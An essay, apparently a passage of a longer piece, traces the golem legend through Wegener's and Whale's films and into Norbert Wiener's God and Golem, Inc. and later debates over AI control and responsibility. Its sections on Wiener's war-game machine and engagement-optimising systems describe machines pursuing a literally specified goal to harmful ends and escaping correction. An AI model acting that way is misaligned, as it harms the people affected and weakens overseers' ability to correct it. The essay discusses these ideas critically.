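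Whale could have taken the drowning of Maria from sources other than *The Golem*. Scifist traces the scene to Webling's play, and Shelley's novel has two related episodes. In the first, the creature pulls a drowning girl from a river and is shot for it. Later, he seizes a small boy, hoping to make him a companion, and ends up strangling him. *The Golem* is more likely to have contributed the image of a towering figure charmed by a trusting child, though a director who wanted the audience to pity his monster might have thought of that himself.

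### The cameraman and the architect

Karl Freund, who photographed *The Golem*, is the clearest personal link between the film and Universal. He later shot *The Last Laugh* and *Metropolis*, left Germany in 1929 and was working at Universal by 1930. There he shot *Dracula* and *Murders in the Rue Morgue* and directed *The Mummy* (1932).

Universal had assigned Freund to *Frankenstein* when Florey was to direct it, but Whale chose Arthur Edeson. Florey thought this a mistake and called Freund "an expert in unnatural lighting effects". But Freund's camerawork did not guarantee a German look. Taves finds almost no Expressionism in *Dracula*, which Freund shot, and a great deal in *Murders in the Rue Morgue*, which he shot for Florey about a year later.

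Karloff plays a Satanist architect called Poelzig in Universal's 1934 film *The Black Cat*. Price and the reviewer for 366 Weird Movies both connect the name with Hans Poelzig, who designed Wegener's ghetto, and say that the film's director, Edgar G. Ulmer, had been his assistant on *The Golem*. Neither quotes Ulmer or cites a document. The tribute is probably real, because the surname is so unusual, especially for an architect. Ulmer's work on *The Golem* is less certain, since he was born in 1904 and would have been about fifteen at the time. In either case, the name is poor evidence of what Whale's *Frankenstein* took from *The Golem*, because *The Black Cat* was made three years after *Frankenstein* by a different director.

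Gelbin also sees the golem's influence in *Metropolis* and *King Kong* (1933). She calls *Metropolis* a modernist Christian version of the story. The inventor Rotwang, whose name she thinks has Jewish overtones, builds a seductive robot double of the saintly Maria, and the pair recalls Wegener's contrast between Miriam and the Christian women. But she names an older source too, Achim von Arnim's story *Isabella von Ägypten* (1812). In *King Kong* and *Frankenstein*, she sees the golem's physique and a love drama with racial overtones. The love drama fits Kong, who carries off a white woman, far better than Karloff's monster, who barely meets Elizabeth. Price adds that Wegener's ghetto gate may have been a model for the great gate in *King Kong*.

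### A servant and an abandoned creature

Shelley's *Frankenstein* may also have influenced Wegener's golem films. The novel was almost a century old when he shot the first one, and an American company had filmed it in 1910. The rejected love that makes the golem violent in the 1915 film doesn't come from folklore, but Shelley's creature also turns to murder after people recoil from him. There is no direct evidence that Wegener or his co-writer had her novel in mind, but some of what Whale's film seems to owe to the golem may originally have come from *Frankenstein*. Scifist describes a lost American version of *Frankenstein* from 1915, *Life Without Soul*, in which the creature is made of clay, so filmmakers were mixing the two stories early on.

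Loew creates his golem to protect his people and has work for it from the start. Henry wants to find out whether he can create life, and he has no task for his monster or plan for what should happen next. He is kinder at first than the novel's Victor Frankenstein, who runs away as soon as the creature opens its eyes. Henry asks the monster to sit down and opens the roof so that it can see the light. But after the monster kills Fritz, he agrees to let Waldman destroy it and goes home to prepare for his wedding.

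Getting rid of the monster also means killing it, whereas Loew can put the golem aside like a tool by taking out its amulet. The monster has no amulet, so Waldman has to drug it and cut it up, and Henry's first response to the idea of killing it is "It's murder".

Each film gives the violence an outside cause. In *The Golem* it is the spirit Astaroth, and in *Frankenstein* it is a criminal's brain, which Fritz steals after dropping a healthy one. The National Library of Medicine's *Transformation of a Monster* describes the brain as a plot device to explain the monster's urge to kill. Wass objects that the criminal brain undermines the story, because people burn, chain and hunt the monster, which is reason enough for him to turn violent. The objection is sound, since the plot would still make sense without the criminal brain.

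Fenyvesi points out that the two communities also respond differently. The Jews of Prague expect Loew to stop the golem, since he made it. Whale's villagers treat the monster as the enemy and don't hold Henry responsible, although he is more to blame than Loew. Loew could have prevented the killing by locking the amulet away, but Henry would have had to look after the monster.

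## The golem as a name for the thinking machine

The golem became a common comparison for computers. The best-known example is a short book that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1964, the year he died. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. The book won a National Book Award the following year, according to Brain Pickings. Frank Herbert borrowed Wiener's terminology for his novel *Destination: Void* (1966), according to the entry on Wiener in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

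Wiener had already brought up the golem in *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that named the field, where he describes the automata of successive ages. The age of magic had the "bizarre and sinister" golem, Newton's time had clockwork figures on music boxes, and in the nineteenth century people imagined a glorified heat engine. Wiener's own age had doors that opened by photocell and guns that aimed by radar. He then drops the golem because he thinks magical automata neither led to the modern machine nor had much influence on serious philosophy.

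Wiener's later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, mentions the golem in only two passages, despite its title. In the first, Wiener remarks that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have condemned anyone who claimed to build learning machines, unless he had a great patron, as Rabbi Loew had in Emperor Rudolf. Wiener treats the late legend of Loew's golem as history. In the second, on the last page, he writes that the machine "is the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He gives this as his reason for the title, since he has discussed the creative activity of God, man and machine together.

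Wiener uses the golem as an image of creation, a creature made by another creature. An essay in Sapir (2023) takes a similar view, that every golem story is about humans who try to imitate God's creative urge. Wiener's golem never runs amok, and his warnings about machines draw on other stories. He never mentions Wegener's film.

### A program that beat its maker

Wiener discusses three points where he thinks cybernetics touches religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and machines that work with people. He defines a learning system as one that measures its performance against some criterion and changes how it works to score better. His main example is a checkers program by A. L. Samuel of IBM.

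A game-playing machine of this kind gives each legal move a "figure of merit" and plays the move with the highest one. The figure is a weighted combination of factors such as how many pieces the machine has, how freely they can move and how much of the board they command. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning machine goes back over finished games and adjusts the weights to favour whatever tended to win.

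In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. Suppose one move gains a point of command, while another gains one point of mobility and two of pieces. The second move scores higher under 9:4:4, by 12 to 9, but the first scores higher under 10:3:2, by 10 to 7. Changing the weights therefore changes how the machine plays without anyone specifying a move.

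After a day or so of training, Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently for a long time. Wiener admits that Samuel was no expert and that he overtook the program again after some instruction and practice. But his defeats answer the common objection that a machine's intelligence is only what its designer put there. Samuel built the program, but he would have beaten it easily if he had foreseen all its habits.

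Wiener connects this with the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God plays a game for human souls against the Devil, one of his own creatures. The game is real only if God can lose, so Wiener concludes that the God of these stories is not omnipotent. Samuel was limited in the same way, since he could lose to the program he had made. In the film, the golem's disobedience comes from the spirit Astaroth, but a learning machine like Samuel's can surprise its maker by doing what he built it to do.

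The chapters on reproduction are closest to the golem as an artificial human, but in them Wiener instead discusses Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth whose statue of a woman comes to life. The statue at first only looks like a woman, but once alive it also acts like one, which makes it what Wiener calls an "operative image". He argues that a machine can make an operative image of another machine.

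Wiener's method starts with a "black box", a machine whose inside nobody can examine. An engineer feeds it random electrical noise, which over time comes close to every possible signal, so the output shows how the box would respond to anything. The same noise goes into a set of standard devices, D₁, D₂ and so on, chosen so that the outputs of two different devices, multiplied together, average zero over time, while each device's output multiplied by itself averages one. If the black box behaves like the sum a₁D₁ + a₂D₂ + …, then multiplying its output by that of D₁ and averaging gives a₁, because every other term averages zero. These averages can automatically set the dials of a second machine, which then behaves like the first, whatever it looks like. Wiener offers this as proof that mechanical reproduction is possible, and says that living things certainly do it differently.

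Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, notes that Wiener also compared himself and his domineering father to Pygmalion and his statue. She suggests that the golem did not occur to him because his parents had hidden from him that the family was Jewish. Her explanation is guesswork about his childhood, and it can't explain the chapters on reproduction, which he wrote long after discussing the golem in *Cybernetics*.

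### Three stories about magic

Wiener's warnings begin with people he calls gadget worshipers, who are impatient with human unreliability and want subordinates that never talk back. He also suspects, though this is harder to prove, that they want to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to something else. Shipwrecked sailors do this when they draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and firing squads get some blank cartridges among the live ones for the same reason. Wiener expects the official who starts the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way, and a machine would suit this purpose because it seems objective and few people fully understand it. Elsewhere, in a passage that Collet quotes, he compares handing responsibility to a machine to throwing it to the wind, which brings it back as a storm.

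Wiener then retells three stories. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni that has sworn to kill its rescuer, and survives by flattering it back into its jar. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words that stop it. He nearly drowns before his master returns. The third is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. Wiener builds most of his argument on it.

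A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried paw that grants three wishes. He is about to throw it on the fire, but the father rescues it and, against his guest's advice, wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the son works comes to tell them that he has died in an accident. The company admits no responsibility but offers £200 in consolation. At the mother's suggestion, the parents wish him back. When they hear knocking in the night and realise what must be outside, they use the last wish to send it away.

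Wiener thinks magic is dangerous because it is literal and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father wanted £200 and a living son, but he mentioned only the money. Wiener expects automation to be just as literal, especially when machines learn, because a learning machine improves only as measured by its criterion. Anything left out of the criterion has no effect on that measure, however obvious it seemed to the person who wrote the criterion.

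### The war game

Wiener applied this to a learning machine that would decide when to launch atomic weapons, an idea he suspected the United States and Russia were both considering. If the programmers defined victory in some conventional way and didn't include survival in the definition, the machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side.

Adding survival to the definition would fix that omission, but Wiener doubts that anyone could get the rest of it right. War games have always lagged behind real wars. The checkers program could correct its weights using finished games, but there has never been a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Guesses about the damage would have to replace experience, and Wiener points out that armed forces and missile makers have reasons to prefer low guesses.

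People can always ask for the wrong thing, but they usually notice before the end because they compare each stage with what they expected, and they turn back if something looks wrong. Wiener calls this feedback, and in ordinary life a person carries it out. If the feedback is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until the machine has reached its goal, people can no longer turn back. Wiener says he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photocells unless it had a handle for taking over before it hit a tree.

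He has less faith in failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A good pump, for example, breaks down by emptying itself rather than exploding. That works only for dangers the designer understands. The handle is more useful because a driver can react to things the designer never imagined. But the driver still has to see the tree in time, so the handle gives little protection against harm that builds up slowly or out of sight.

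Wiener's remedy is to keep a person involved in the process. For translation, he proposes that a machine offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert choose among them and teach the machine as a schoolteacher would. He thought this was the best anyone could hope for from machine translation, but later systems have done better. His advice about medicine has held up better. He thought a machine may help a doctor pick out symptoms, but he expected that one that completed the diagnosis alone, by a fixed policy, would sooner or later cause many deaths.

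### Why he needed the paw

The golem of the Sabbath legend would have illustrated this argument badly. It rampages because Loew forgot to switch it off, and he had given it no order that it could have misread as a command to rampage. The film is closer to the paw, since the assistant sends the golem after his rival and it probably goes further than he intended.

| | Sabbath legend | Wegener's film | "The Monkey's Paw" |
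|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Loew forgets to take out the paper, and the golem rages | The assistant puts the amulet back and sends the golem after Florian; it kills him and sets the house on fire | The father receives £200 because his son has died |
| Who is at fault | Loew, through an oversight | The assistant above all, and Loew for leaving the amulet within reach | The father, who ignored a warning and named only the sum |
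| What stops it | Loew takes out the paper or replaces it | A child pulls out the amulet by accident | The last wish sends the dead son away, but nothing undoes the death |

Both golems can be stopped with something like the handle Wiener wanted in his car. In the story of the monkey's paw, the son is already dead when the parents learn how their wish was granted, so the kind of off switch that would have saved Prague could not have saved the family. Wiener was worried about mistakes like the parents'.

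Later writers often merge the Prague legend with Wiener's ideas. Collet explains the Prague disaster in Wiener's terms, saying that the rabbi gives orders that seem clear but the golem cannot adapt them to new situations. But a few pages earlier she tells the Sabbath legend, in which no order goes wrong.

### Scholem names a computer

A year after Wiener's book, the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot named its new computer after the golem. The machine replaced WEIZAC, Israel's first computer, and the historian Gershom Scholem suggested the name Golem Aleph, or "Golem One". Chaim Pekeris, who led the computer project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain why. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the speech Scholem gave there on 17 June 1965.

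Scholem mainly compared the symbols behind the two golems. The old one needed twenty-two Hebrew letters and the computer only zero and one, a simplification he thought the old Kabbalists would have welcomed. He also said that the golem of Prague grew as it raged, whereas computers would shrink. Another advantage of the computer was that it seemed able to learn and improve, while he doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes. According to Collet, he took speech as the sign of spontaneous intelligence and found both golems sadly lacking in it. He also described Wiener and John von Neumann, another mathematician behind the modern computer, as Loew's spiritual descendants.

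Scholem's speech was partly a joke. He complained that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and ended by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". But unlike Wiener, he used the golem as a warning. His warning was about the machine's behaviour, and he didn't raise Wiener's concern about badly worded requests.

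### Control, blame and speech

The comparison is still most familiar as a way to express the fear of losing control. Ambrus (2020) proposes the golem, a powerful servant, as a model for understanding Facebook. *Megállítható-e a Gólem?* ("Can the Golem Be Stopped?"), a 2026 column in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, applies the comparison to recent warnings from leading AI scientists.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, coined the term "Gollem-class AIs" in a talk the center released in March 2023 as *The AI Dilemma*. The extra "l" comes from an abbreviation of "generative large language multimodal models", systems that produce text, images and sound. Harris said the name referred to inanimate things in folklore that suddenly gain abilities nobody built into them, and added that he did not mean the systems had minds or goals of their own.

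That is a loose reading of the legend. Golems in the stories tend to lack abilities that people expect, such as speech, and Loew's golem causes trouble through its strength, not a new skill. Samuel's checkers program is a better precedent for abilities that surprise the maker.

The same talk contains a good test of Wiener's argument. Harris and Raskin describe engineers who set social media systems to maximise engagement, meaning roughly how long people keep scrolling. They blame this goal for addiction, shorter attention spans and polarisation, none of which anyone intended. If they are right, the systems fulfilled the engineers' request literally, as the paw does with wishes. Wiener's point about feedback fits less well, because the companies could see the results and could have changed the goal at any time. On Harris and Raskin's account, they had a strong reason not to, because they were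 competing with one another for attention.

Other writers focus more on who is responsible for the damage. In *El golem no contestaba* (Perfil, 2026), the Argentine author Joan Cwaik discusses Pope Leo XIV's recent warning to AI researchers that giving AI systems legal rights or an identity could hide human responsibility and leave an injured person facing a faceless entity. Cwaik finds the same view in the Prague legend, where nobody thinks of putting the golem on trial. The rabbi is to blame because he made it and failed to switch it off in time.

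The question is practical in Argentina, where President Javier Milei has defended the idea of legal personality for companies run by AI. Cwaik grants that a company with assets can pay compensation. The dispute is therefore about whether the company's money would add to its makers' liability or replace it, and he fears it would replace it.

Moskovitz (2026), in *AI and Religion*, assigns blame more widely. In his view, if a weapon run by Elon Musk's AI model Grok kills someone, Musk and the shareholders have killed too. He also blames anyone who trains or prompts a network of AI agents to rob a bank by hacking. Wegener's film fits the bank robbery case better than the legend does, because in the film one man makes the golem and another misuses it.

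Cwaik also discusses the Talmud's Rabbi Zeira, who recognised an artificial man by his silence. A chatbot would have given Zeira a polite, well-written reply, so Cwaik concludes that the old test no longer works and that people now have to ask whether something that speaks so well can still be nobody.

He is right that silence no longer identifies a machine. But although Zeira concluded from a golem's silence that it wasn't a person, he wouldn't necessarily have accepted fluent speech as proof of one. Jewish tradition also has a talking golem, which warned Jeremiah against making it, and he and his son still unmade it.

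### Does the comparison hide the makers?

One objection is that a golem is the wrong picture for software. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term from the start, and that its inventors also chose it to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics. In her view, engineers who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on what their audiences know from science fiction. Her examples are robots and talking computers, but the argument applies to the golem too. A clay man who wakes up and wrecks the city suggests a single creature with a will. The image draws attention to what the machine might do next, and away from the people who chose its goal, sold it and connected it to something dangerous.

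The best reply is Cwaik's, that behind every golem there is a rabbi. The maker never disappears from the legend, and the clay has no purpose of its own. In this respect the golem is a better comparison for the thinking machine than the robot uprising, in which the machines become the enemy.

The reply works less well for the film, where Astaroth also has a claim on the golem. It also depends on which part of the story people remember. Michael Rosen's book connects golems with AI, and in *Review of "Like Silicon from Clay" by Michael Rosen*, Herman says his own interest in golems began at school, when he learned about the 1920 film. He liked the idea of a strong, silent protector who would deal with bullies. Readers who picture that protector, or a monster loose in the streets, may not think about the rabbi at all.

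Unlike the golem, an AI system also usually has no single person in charge of it. Loew could shape his golem, give it orders and stop it himself, whereas a company divides these jobs among thousands of employees and then hands the system to customers who give it orders of their own. The "Inc." in Wiener's title therefore fits modern AI better than the legend does. Someone must still answer for the damage, as in the legend, but the legend offers little help in deciding who.
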